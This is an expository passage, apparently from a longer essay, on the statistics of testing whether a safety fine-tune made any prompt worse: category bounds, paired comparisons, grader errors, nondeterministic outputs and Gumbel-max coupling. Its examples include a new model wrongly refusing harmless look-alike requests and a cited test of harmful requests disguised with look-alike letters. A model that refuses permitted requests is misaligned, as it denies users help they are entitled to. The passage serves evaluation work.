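Categories require no such assumption, because the developer can assign them before running either model. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the best possible bounds on the share harmed when researchers know something about each unit in advance. These bounds come from applying the classical bounds within each category and averaging the results, weighted by category size.

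Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts are dangerous requests and half are harmless requests that resemble them. The new model does much better on the dangerous ones but refuses too many of the harmless ones.

| | Old rate | New rate | Share that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 65% | 99% | 0 to 1% |
| Harmless requests that resemble them | 95% | 81% | 14 to 19% |
| All prompts, without using categories | 80% | 90% | 0 to 10% |
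| All prompts, using categories | 80% | 90% | 7 to 10% |

The pass rate on the harmless requests fell by 14 points, so at least 14% of them got worse, which is 70 prompts, or 7% of the whole list. Sorting the prompts into two groups is therefore enough to refute the claim that the fine-tune never makes any prompt worse, even though the overall pass rates are the same 80% and 90% as in the running example.

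The upper limit stays at 10% because in both categories it equals the new model's failure rate, and the two rates average to the overall failure rate. Splitting by category lowers the upper limit only if the old model's pass rate is the tighter constraint in some categories. It raises the lower limit when the new model does worse in some categories and gains elsewhere hide those losses.

Kallus also covers policies that choose a treatment by category. Here, the developer could keep the old model for harmless requests and use the new one only for dangerous ones, if it could tell them apart before a model answers. No harmless request would then get worse, and at most 1% of the dangerous ones would. The upper limit on the number of prompts made worse across the whole list would fall from 100 to 5, and the overall pass rate would rise to 97%.

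These figures assume the category pass rates are known. In a split comparison, each model would receive about 250 harmless requests, and the standard error of the 14-point fall would be about 2.8 points. The developer could still say with 95% confidence that at least 47 harmless requests got worse.

Smaller categories can reveal harm that larger ones hide, but they also produce drops by chance. Suppose there are 50 categories of 20 prompts, both models would pass 16 prompts in each, and the fine-tune changed nothing. If each model answers ten prompts per category, the new model will appear worse in about 29% of categories. A developer who added up only these apparent drops would conclude that at least 7% of prompts got worse, although none did. Testing 20 categories separately at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm up to 64% of the time. Kallus develops a method that gives valid,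 cautious bounds even when most of the estimates behind them are wrong. A developer with a modest list may do better to choose a few large categories before seeing any results and divide the 5% error rate among them.

Categories can also confirm the claim in special cases. Kallus proves that the share harmed is known exactly only if, in practically every category, at least one treatment always gives the same result. Suppose the old model failed every jailbreak prompt and the new one passes 60% of them, while on an equal number of ordinary requests the pass rate rose from 95% to 100%. Based on the overall pass rates alone, 47.5% and 80%, up to 20% of prompts could have got worse. The split shows that none did, because the old model passed no jailbreak prompts and the new model fails no ordinary requests.

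### When the new model never fails

That conclusion requires the new model to pass every ordinary request, including those sent to the old model. A split comparison shows only that the new model passed the requests it received. But when the list is fixed, splitting it at random also limits how many of the other requests the new model could fail.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 prompts go to the new model and it passes all 500. Let M be the number of prompts on the whole list that it would fail. All M must have gone to the old model. The first had a chance of 500 in 1,000 of doing so. Given that it did, the second had a chance of 499 in 999, and so on. The probability that the new model received none of them is

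(500/1,000) × (499/999) × … × ((500 − M + 1)/(1,000 − M + 1)).

| Prompts the new model would fail (M) | Probability that it received none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% |

If the new model failed five of the prompts, a perfect result would occur only 3.1% of the time, so the developer can rule out five or more failures with 95% confidence. With four failures, a perfect result would occur 6.2% of the time, which is too often to rule out four. Up to four failures may therefore remain among the 500 prompts that went to the old model. Since the new model fails every prompt that got worse, the developer can also be 95% confident that at most four prompts got worse.

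This is the strongest support a split comparison can give the no-harm claim. It depends on the split being random. If someone had picked the 500 prompts by hand, the new model might fail all of the others. The limit doesn't grow with the list. It is still four for an even split of 100,000 prompts with no observed failures, because each failing prompt has about an even chance of going to the new model.

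What does change the limit is the share of prompts that the new model receives. If it passes all of them, the limits for a list of 1,000 are:

| Prompts sent to the new model | Failing prompts that may remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4 |
| 750 | 2 |
| 900 | 1 |
| 950 | 0 |

The limit rises quickly with the number of failures. If the new model fails one of 500 prompts, it may fail up to seven on the whole list, including that one. If it fails 50, as in the running example, it may fail up to 117. The old model would also fail some of these prompts, but the split comparison can't show how many.

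This calculation uses only the new model's results and relies on the fact that a prompt the new model passes cannot have got worse. The argument also works in reverse. If the old model fails all 500 of its prompts, it would pass at most four on the whole list, and only those could get worse. A developer who can send 950 text prompts to the new model can usually send it the other 50 as well, and would then see all its failures on the list without having to infer any.

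## What is settled by running every prompt on both models?

A developer who can run all 1,000 prompts on the new model can usually run them on the old one as well. Suppose for now that each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and that the grader never makes a mistake. The developer can then count the prompts that passed under the old model and failed under the new one. This count has no margin of error, because every prompt has a result from both models. If the count is zero, no prompt on the list got worse.

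### A count instead of an estimate

In the running example, acceptable answers rise from 80% to 90%, but the fine-tune could have worsened anywhere from 0 to 100 prompts. The table below shows both extremes. The first number in each cell is for a fine-tune that worsened no prompts, and the second is for one that worsened 100.

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 800 or 700 | 0 or 100 | 800 |
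| Old model fails | 100 or 200 | 100 or 0 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A split comparison can't distinguish the two fine-tunes because it can only estimate the totals, which are the same for both. A paired comparison gives the count in each of the four cells, so the developer can tell which fine-tune it was. It also identifies the prompts that the fine-tune broke, so the developer can see, for instance, that most are harmless questions about household chemicals.

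To count the worsened prompts, the developer can run the new model on all 1,000 prompts and the old model only on the 100 that the new model failed, because a worsened prompt has to fail under the new model. Graded scores can also be compared prompt by prompt. Subtracting the old score from the new one on each prompt would reveal the fine-tune that lowered 999 scores slightly and raised one a lot.

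### Splitting the same prompts again

Chen and colleagues proved that the distribution of results over all possible splits determines how many prompts on a fixed list got worse, but a split comparison uses only one split. This limit is unavoidable with patients because, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, nobody can undo a medical treatment to get another independent result.

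Chen and colleagues do not discuss language models, so the next step is an inference from their theorem. With prompts, a developer can carry out the reassignments that are only hypothetical in the theorem, which makes the formal identification practical.

The developer could actually split the same 1,000 prompts many times and record the two pass counts each time. About 20 splits would usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of −0.67, which means that no prompts broke, from one of +0.17, which means that 100 did. But a single broken prompt changes the covariance only from −20.0 to −19.8, and detecting that from the counts would take more than ten thousand splits. It is much quicker to record the result for each prompt and then swap the two groups. After the second split, every prompt has been through both models, and the developer can see whether any got worse. Kline and Masten object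 that the textbook definition treats data nobody has as if they were available, but this matters much less when the developer can collect the data in an afternoon.

### McNemar's test is about the average

The usual significance test for a paired table of passes and failures is McNemar's test. It ignores the prompts that had the same result under both models and checks whether the rest split between worse and improved more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of automatic graders, describes the exact version as a two-sided binomial test with probability 0.5. If W prompts got worse and I prompts improved, the p-value is the probability that W + I fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly.

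The hypothesis under test is that worsening and improvement are equally likely, or in other words that the two models have the same pass rate. That is a different claim from no harm, and the two can come apart in every direction:

| Worsened | Improved | p-value | Did any prompt get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | practically 0 | no |
| 100 | 200 | practically 0 | yes |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | yes |
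| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | yes |
| 0 | 5 | 0.06 | no |

The fourth row has a real counterpart. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests, spelled with look-alike letters from another alphabet, to a model at each published stage of the training that turned it into an assistant. Refusals fell from 99 at the first stage to 94 at the last. Five prompts went from refused to not refused and none went the other way, which gave p = 0.06 on McNemar's test. They correctly conclude that the test did not establish a change in the refusal rate. But if the answers were repeatable and the grader was right, those five prompts got worse, regardless of the p-value.

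The test is useful when the prompts stand for a larger source. In one of Wang's examples, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The second model did better on these questions, but the gap is far too small to conclude that it would do better on another 100, even if neither model's answers ever vary. This uncertainty disappears if only the given questions matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published. A fixed evaluation set is similar. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question, which Wang calls prediction noise.

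### Answers that vary at temperature zero

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by scoring every possible next token and then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should get the same answer, though in practice answers often vary. At higher temperatures the answers are random by design, which makes it harder to say what "worse" means.

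The cause is rounding. Computers store each number with limited digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the same prompt can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the programs on its chips may break up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server. An identical batch would give identical scores, but a user can't control the rest of the batch.

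The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed. When the company replaced the programs with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, these versions took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

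A tiny change in the scores alters which token a model picks only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, and all 62 were among the 4.3% where the top two scores were closest. Processing the text alone a second time changed none of the choices. Such changes are rare per token, but a long answer gives them many chances to occur. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

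Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that a quick check for this problem can miss it. Batching had no effect on the scores of 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but it affected more than half of the scores of 384-token texts in batches of 8 or 16. A developer who tested repeatability only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the answers never vary. Storing numbers with more digits eliminated the changed choices in their test but required roughly twice as much memory and computation.

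Most differences in wording don't affect whether an answer is acceptable, but some do. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their runs at temperature zero, only 12% to 58% of answers were identical to those from the first run, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused changed. They attribute this to batching, though their grader, itself a hosted language model, may have caused some of the changed verdicts. Nearly as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, so refusal rates hardly moved. At those rates, a developer who compared a model with itself on 1,000 prompts would find about 5 to 20 that seemed to have got worse. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports slightly more encouraging results for refusals by models of similar size. At temperature zero, a single run agreed with the overall verdict from several runs 98.7% of the time, leaving 13 disagreements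 per 1,000 prompts.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* uses one answer per model at temperature zero and treats the negative flips as deterministic. The flips may well repeat on the same hardware with the same batches, but different batches would probably make some of them disappear and new ones appear.

A developer who controls the hardware can fix the batches or use programs whose output doesn't depend on them. The count of worsened prompts is then exact for that configuration. But if the product runs on ordinary servers, a prompt that passed in the test may fail for a user who sends it when the servers are busy.

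### Mistakes by the grader

Even perfectly repeatable answers can produce false flips if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose both models give acceptable answers to all 1,000 prompts, in different words, and the grader wrongly fails 1% of acceptable answers at random. A prompt seems to have got worse if the grader correctly passes the old answer and wrongly fails the new one. The expected number of such prompts is

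1,000 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 9.9.

About ten prompts will therefore appear worse and about ten better, while both pass rates stay near 99%. The chance that no prompt falsely appears worse is about 1 in 20,000. That chance would reach 50% only if the grader wrongly failed no more than about 7 in 10,000 acceptable answers.

Developers often use another language model as the grader, and these graders are far less accurate than that on safety questions. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model grader disagreed with human labels for hate speech on 112 of 900 new texts, or 12.4%. The grader in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) disagreed with human experts on 36 of 270 answers. It missed 26 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones, about 13% of each group. One of the better results is in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*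 (2026), where a grader and a human reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether 185 answers gave harmful help. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) Zhang and colleagues discarded a grader that in effect detected whether the model had answered at all and reported successful attacks in 61% to 70% of answers to harmless requests.

It also isn't clear what a perfect grader would be, since people disagree too. The two experts who checked the 270 answers reached a kappa of only 0.69 with each other.

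Grading errors distort the comparison more if they are more common for one model than for the other. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked a grader on agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. The grader wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe answers from agents without memory and 112 of 678 from agents with it. If a grader had the first error rate on the old model and the second on the new one, and both models gave acceptable answers to all 1,000 prompts, about 158 prompts would seem to have got worse and 38 to have improved. The pass rate would seem to fall by 12 points.

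Safety fine-tuning could easily cause such a difference, because it changes a model's style as well as its decisions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy depended on which model had written the answer and which attack had prompted it. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. This result probably overstates the problem for ordinary evaluations, because people labelled only answers that another grader had flagged as harmful, and many of those were hard cases. Simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) suggest that using a shared correction biases the comparison, so it is better to estimate the grader's error rate separately for each model. This helps with the pass rates, but it doesn't show the developer which individual verdicts are wrong.

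A model grader may also give a different verdict when it grades the same answers again. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge which of two fixed answers was better for each of 500 prompts, at temperature zero and with a fixed model version. Repeating the grading moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome (a win for either answer, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. When the grader gave only a verdict, without reasoning first, between 2.0% and 7.0% of outcomes changed. In other studies at temperature zero, 6.4% of verdicts changed in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), and 2.8% and 7.9% changed for the two graders in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). These figures may not apply to pass-or-fail grading, because choosing between two answers is often a close call.

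If the table shows 15 worsened prompts, someone can read the 30 answers in about an hour and discard the false alarms. This check makes a claim of harm quite trustworthy, but it does much less for a claim of no harm, because a worsened prompt goes unnoticed among the hundreds that seem fine if the grader wrongly passes the bad answer. If the grader passes 13% of bad answers and the fine-tune broke one prompt, there is a 13% chance that the table misses it. To rule this out, someone has to read the new model's answer to every prompt that the grader passed, and check the old answer wherever the new one is unacceptable.

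### When more than the model changed

Developers often reuse the old model's results from its release and run only the new model. The comparison is still paired, but more than the model may have changed between the two runs. Someone may have edited the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), adjusted a safety filter, updated a search tool or switched to a new version of the grader.

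Changes to a system prompt can make a model perform noticeably worse. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported on several weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant. One cause was an instruction to be less wordy, added to the system prompt on April 16. Combined with other changes to the prompt, it made the assistant worse at coding, and the company removed it on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the underlying models had not changed. A developer who tested an old model in the product before April 16 and a new one in the days after would have blamed the new model for the instruction's effect. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

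Whether to hold the system prompt, filter and tools constant depends on the claim. A developer who claims that the fine-tune made no prompt worse should keep them the same for both models. If the claim is about the new release as a whole, each model should run with the settings that its users got or will get, and any flip counts, whatever caused it. Both claims require the same grader for both models, so if the grader's version has changed, the developer should regrade the old answers.

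Some changes happen without the developer's knowledge, particularly when a tool or the grader belongs to another company. The best protection is to run each prompt on both models back to back, choosing at random which model goes first. Suppose a tool changes once, halfway through the evaluation. If the developer runs every prompt on the old model before starting on the new one, the change may affect every pair of runs, whereas with back-to-back runs, at most one pair has one run before the change and the other after it.

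If the two runs of a prompt are a week apart, the tool may change between them. Randomising the order of the runs makes such a change equally likely to favour either model, so its effects tend to cancel in the pass rates. But the change can still turn a pass into a failure on individual prompts, and the developer would count those as worsened. Keeping the two runs close together is therefore more important for the no-harm count than randomising their order.

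A developer can measure the remaining noise by running the old model twice, mixed in with the new model's runs. Yorke recommends this repeat for any evaluation that relies on individual verdicts. If 12 prompts seem to get worse between the two runs of the old model, 15 between the old model and the new one is weak evidence of harm. That result is also no evidence of safety, because the repeat doesn't show which of the 15 are noise, and one real case makes the no-harm claim false.

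## What does "worse" mean when a model's answers are random?

Most deployed models sample their answers, so the same prompt can fail on one run and not on another. Its failure probability under a given model is the share of runs that would fail if the developer could repeat the prompt indefinitely. "No prompt got worse" can then mean that no prompt's failure probability rises (the probability reading), or that no run that would have been acceptable under the old model becomes a failure under the new one (the run reading).

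If the old model grants a request for a phishing e-mail in 2% of runs and the new model grants it in 1%, the prompt improved on the probability reading. Whether it also improved on the run reading depends on whether the new model's failures come in runs where the old model would have failed too.

Repeated runs can settle the probability reading as precisely as the number of runs allows, but they can't settle the run reading. Ten thousand runs of each model would give about 200 failures from the old model and 100 from the new one, but the data don't show which old run to pair with which new run. Each run uses only one model, just as each prompt in a split comparison goes to only one model. The proof that group averages can't rule out worsened prompts therefore also applies to the runs of a single prompt.

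### Matching old runs with new ones

A rule that says which run of the old model goes with which run of the new one is called a coupling. For the phishing prompt, three couplings give these results:

| | Both pass | Improved | Worsened | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New failures always coincide with old ones | 98% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Independent runs | 97.02% | 1.98% | 0.98% | 0.02% |
| New failures never coincide with old ones | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

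In every row, the old model fails 2% of the time and the new one fails 1% of the time. The share of worsened runs can be anywhere from 0 to 1%, the range that the earlier limits give for pass rates of 98% and 99%.

A developer who runs each model separately gets the middle row. The old model passes with probability 0.98 and the new one fails with probability 0.01, so a prompt flips from acceptable to unacceptable with probability 0.98%. If the developer runs 500 such prompts once on each model, about five will flip this way. The chance of seeing no flips is below 1%, even though the fine-tune halved every prompt's failure probability. Comparing the old model with itself would produce even more flips, about ten.

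If a prompt's failure probability rises, the prompt got worse on both readings, because under any coupling some runs must have gotten worse. As with group averages, a lower failure probability doesn't show that no run got worse.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) concludes that an individual's counterfactual outcome is generally a random variable rather than a well-defined quantity to estimate. Treating it as fixed is an extra assumption made for convenience. For the phishing prompt, the developer would have to assume that every run has a fixed counterfactual outcome.

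### Giving both models the same random numbers

Unlike doctors, developers can repeat a test with the same randomness, because a computer generates the randomness in a model's answers. If both models receive the same random numbers, each run of the old model pairs naturally with the new model's run on those numbers.

The usual method is Gumbel-max sampling. At each step of an answer, the sampler draws a random number for each possible next token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its probability under the model.

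*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) gives an example with two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities change from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30%. The sampler picks the token with the higher total of log probability plus random number. Suppose the random numbers are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. The totals are −0.21 and −0.42 before the change and −0.06 and −0.70 after it, so the sampler picks A both times. If B's random number is 0.9 instead, the sampler picks B before the change (−0.02 against −0.21) and A after it (−0.06 against −0.30). No random numbers can make the sampler switch from A to B, because the change raised A's total and lowered B's.

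They used this to ask how a model's answer would have continued if one word had been different. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) apply it to comparisons between models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. They prove that if a prompt has only two possible answers, each one token long, then the model more likely to give the better answer never gives a worse answer than the other model when both use the same random numbers. For the phishing prompt, that would mean 1% of runs improve and none worsen, as in the top row of the table.

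When two identical copies of a model share random numbers, they give identical answers, whereas in independent runs each copy would seem to beat the other on some prompts. Sharing random numbers leaves each model's own failure probability unchanged, so it doesn't bias the comparison of pass rates, and it can reduce the number of samples needed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models on computer science questions and needed 40% fewer samples for the same precision. For very similar models, the reduction reached 75%. They expect the method to work well for fine-tuned versions of the same model. It requires access to the models' token probabilities and, in its simple form, a shared vocabulary of tokens. A developer comparing a model with its own fine-tune will usually have both.

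In practice, the developer can start both models from the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers, but each prompt should have its own seed. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that reusing one seed for all the questions in a pass made questions right or wrong together. If the random numbers at a given step favour the answer "B", they favour it in every question answered at that step. Ali detected no such pattern in twelve sets of runs with a separate seed for each answer.

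If the developer has logged the old model's answers but not the random numbers used to generate them, they can still draw random numbers that would have produced those answers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) provides an algorithm for this.

Two answers generated with the same random numbers become less closely linked as they get longer, because one different word changes the probabilities of everything after it. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The new story followed the original closely at first, but it ended with the captain getting her lost love back, whereas the original ended with her in tears after the treasure island faded away. In the same way, a fine-tune can turn an acceptable answer into a bad one on the same random numbers,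 even if it makes bad answers rarer overall.

### Why the choice of coupling is a convention

The guarantee of no worsened runs can fail even for one-token answers if there are more than two of them. Suppose the phishing prompt has three possible openings, each a single token, and the opening decides whether the model refuses:

| Opening | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 49% | 10% |
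| "No" | 49% | 89% |
| "Sure" | 2% | 1% |

The fine-tune halved the failure probability and changed the usual wording of the refusal. Gumbel-max sampling is only one way to turn these probabilities into an answer. A sampler could instead draw a single number between 0 and 1, lay the tokens end to end along a line, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the one on which the number falls. The share of worsened runs then depends on the order of the tokens:

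| Coupling | Worsened runs | Improved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random numbers for each model | 0.98% | 1.98% |
| Shared Gumbel numbers | 0.13% | 1.13% |
| One shared number, order "Sorry", "No", "Sure" | 0% | 1% |
| One shared number, order "Sorry", "Sure", "No" | 1% | 2% |

With "Sure" at the end of the line, the old model complies when the number is above 0.98 and the new one when it is above 0.99, so the old model fails in every run where the new one does. With "Sure" in the middle, the old model complies between 0.49 and 0.51 and the new one between 0.10 and 0.11, where the old model would have said "Sorry", so every failure of the new model counts as a worsened run. Shared Gumbel numbers give a few worsened runs because the fine-tune reduced "Sorry" much more than "Sure", so "Sure" sometimes outscores "Sorry" in the new model when it didn't in the old one.

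Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use the same kind of reordering to show that mechanisms with identical probabilities can imply different answers about what would have happened otherwise, and that no data can distinguish them. They prefer the Gumbel-max mechanism because it satisfies counterfactual stability. Roughly, this means that a change should not switch the outcome from A to B unless it raised B's probability relative to A's. They prove that with two outcomes this condition, though it seems sensible, implies monotonicity. So if a developer applies it directly to pass and fail, and the pass rate rises, the finding that no run got worse follows from the choice of coupling.

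Other mechanisms also satisfy the condition, and Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's argument that whether the condition is appropriate depends on the application. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) treats Gumbel-max as one of the possible couplings between two distributions. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) instead treats the two potential outcomes as independent when the randomness is irreducible. On that view, the run reading would be false for almost any prompt with random results, even when a developer compares a model with itself.

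Counting the runs that get worse when the old and new models use the same random numbers is a poor way to measure harm to users, because the count depends on the sampler. A deployed model uses a particular sampler, which determines what the old model would have answered with the same random numbers, so a developer could report the count along with the sampler and seeds. But replacing that sampler with another that gives the same probabilities might change the share of worsened runs from 0 to 1% without any user being able to notice a difference.

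The choice of coupling can also affect published rankings. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of answers to 500 chat questions. With independent runs, a Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place among six models, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared random numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone ranked first. A win rate counts pairs of runs in which one answer beats the other, so it depends on the coupling, just like the number of worsened runs.

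### The Russian roulette argument

Statisticians have argued about a closely related problem in medicine. Some have proposed turning "first do no harm" into a rule that gives more weight to killing a patient than to saving one. Such a rule depends on what would have happened under the other treatment. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) shows that it can lead to absurd treatment recommendations when outcomes are random.

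In their example, a person has to play Russian roulette. The status quo is a gun that kills with probability 1/6, and the alternative is one that kills with probability 1/7. Switching is obviously better. They assume that the two guns' results are independent, which gives four possibilities:

| With the 1/6 gun | With the 1/7 gun | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
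| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |

The expected value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so following the rule means choosing the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this "makes no sense".

The phishing prompt can produce the same mistake. With independent runs, 1.98% of pairs improve and 0.98% get worse. A developer who gives worsened pairs three times the weight of improved ones would keep the old model, even though it fails twice as often.

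Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is to first average over the spin of each gun, which gives survival probabilities of 5/6 and 6/7, and only then count losses double. The value of switching becomes 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which is positive.

Gelman and Mikhaeil don't want to average over everything, though. In their second example, one antidote to a deadly snakebite fails for the 1/6 of people who have a genetic condition, and another fails for the 1/7 who have an unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so a doctor might reasonably hesitate. When each person's result is a stable fact about that person, Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the fixed potential outcomes and the extra weight on harm.

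A third example falls between these two. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it could act to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's result is fixed, but no relevant difference separates the two groups, so Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the results as random. A random seed is similar because it determines which runs fail, but those runs have nothing else in common that anyone would care about.

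Gelman and Mikhaeil's argument supports the probability reading when applied to language models. Runs of the same prompt are like spins of the gun, so the developer should average over them. Prompts are more like snakebite patients, because they differ in lasting ways. If the new model refuses questions about household cleaners more often, the people who ask them are worse off, even if the model fails less often on phishing requests. Gelman and Mikhaeil also describe a mixed case, in which headache patients differ in type and some types respond to treatment only some of the time. They average over each patient's outcomes but still consider whether the treatment harms some patients. This corresponds to comparing failure probabilities prompt by prompt.

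### The axiomatic reply

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend decision rules that depend on what would have happened under a different choice. Gelman and Mikhaeil had said that such rules violate the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the standard conditions for coherent choices between gambles. One axiom requires that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Koch and colleagues reply that the rules can violate the axioms if someone cares only about what actually happens, but satisfy them if an outcome includes the decision and the results of every option, taken or not. Their proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to this larger set of outcomes.

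They also argue that the supposedly absurd advice makes sense in other settings. A judge can release an arrested person or demand cash bail, which may lead to detention. Suppose 5/6 of people would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 if the judge demanded bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks it much worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release.

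The bail example doesn't quite answer the roulette example. It is persuasive because we imagine particular people whom detention would push into crime. Gelman and Mikhaeil already accept such reasoning in the snakebite case, where we also imagine particular people. If rearrest were as random as the spin of a revolver's cylinder, it would be harder to see why the judge should prefer the option with more rearrests.

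Koch and colleagues' objections to averaging first are more serious. One is that the method doesn't give a unique answer. If 1 means survival and 0 means death, and y₀ and y₁ are the results with the old and new gun, the value of switching can be written as

0.5 × (1 − y₀) × y₁ − y₀ × (1 − y₁).

This gives the same values as the earlier rule whenever both results are 0 or 1. But with the survival probabilities 5/6 and 6/7, it gives −1/21 again, and the advice is to keep the more dangerous gun. Koch and colleagues point out that this version amounts to assuming independent results, so for a language model it is the run reading with independent runs. The developer still has to choose between the readings.

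They also show that averaging first can violate one of the axioms on the larger set of outcomes, and that in a choice between two options it usually reduces to comparing the two averages, so harm gets no extra weight. The second objection is weaker for a list of prompts, because the developer averages over runs but not over prompts, and an increase in one prompt's failure probability can still get extra weight. Suppose one prompt's failure probability falls from 2% to 1% and another's rises from 1% to 1.8%. The average failure probability falls, but if increases count double, the value of the update is (1 − 2 × 0.8) / 2 = −0.3 percentage points.

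In a blog post that responds to the paper *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* and shares its title, Gelman says he still doesn't "see the appeal of utility functions based on counterfactuals".

Koch and colleagues' theorem supports the run reading only by showing that a developer can coherently care about it, and doesn't supply the missing coupling. They cite Koch and Imai's result that the expected value of such a rule can always be calculated from the separate distributions only if the rule adds up a separate score for each potential outcome. A penalty for "acceptable before, failed now" depends on both outcomes together, so it doesn't meet this condition. In a choice between two models, a rule that meets it always ranks them the same way as some rule that considers only the answers users actually get.

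The run reading has a further problem when answers have more than two grades and the developer releases several updates. Koch and colleagues give an example with three lotteries, which can stand for three versions of a model answering the same prompt. Each version produces one of three scores with equal probability:

| Version | Possible scores | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | Y in 5 of 9 pairs |
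| Y | 1, 6, 8 | Z in 5 of 9 pairs |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | X in 5 of 9 pairs |

If runs are independent, a developer could replace Z with Y, Y with X and X with Z. Each update would improve more runs than it worsened, yet the developer would end up with the original model. Koch and colleagues answer that each comparison concerns a different situation, so the preferences on the larger set of outcomes contain no cycle. They are right, but this wouldn't help the developer decide which version to release.

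In *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), Sawant and Stensrud show that similar cycles can arise when people rank medical treatments this way. Koch and colleagues report that one of the paper's examples produces a cycle under every possible coupling, so matching runs differently wouldn't remove it. Sawant and Stensrud contrast this notion of harm with one based only on the expected result under each treatment separately. Comparing failure probabilities fits the second notion. Each version of the model has one failure probability per prompt, so if that probability never rises from one update to the next, it can't be higher for the last version than for the first.

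## How many runs would show that no prompt got worse?

If "worse" means a higher failure probability, a developer can check the claim that no prompt got worse by running each prompt many times on both models and comparing the shares of runs that fail. The number of runs needed depends on how large a rise the developer will ignore and how many prompts the claim covers.

### Why the claim needs a margin

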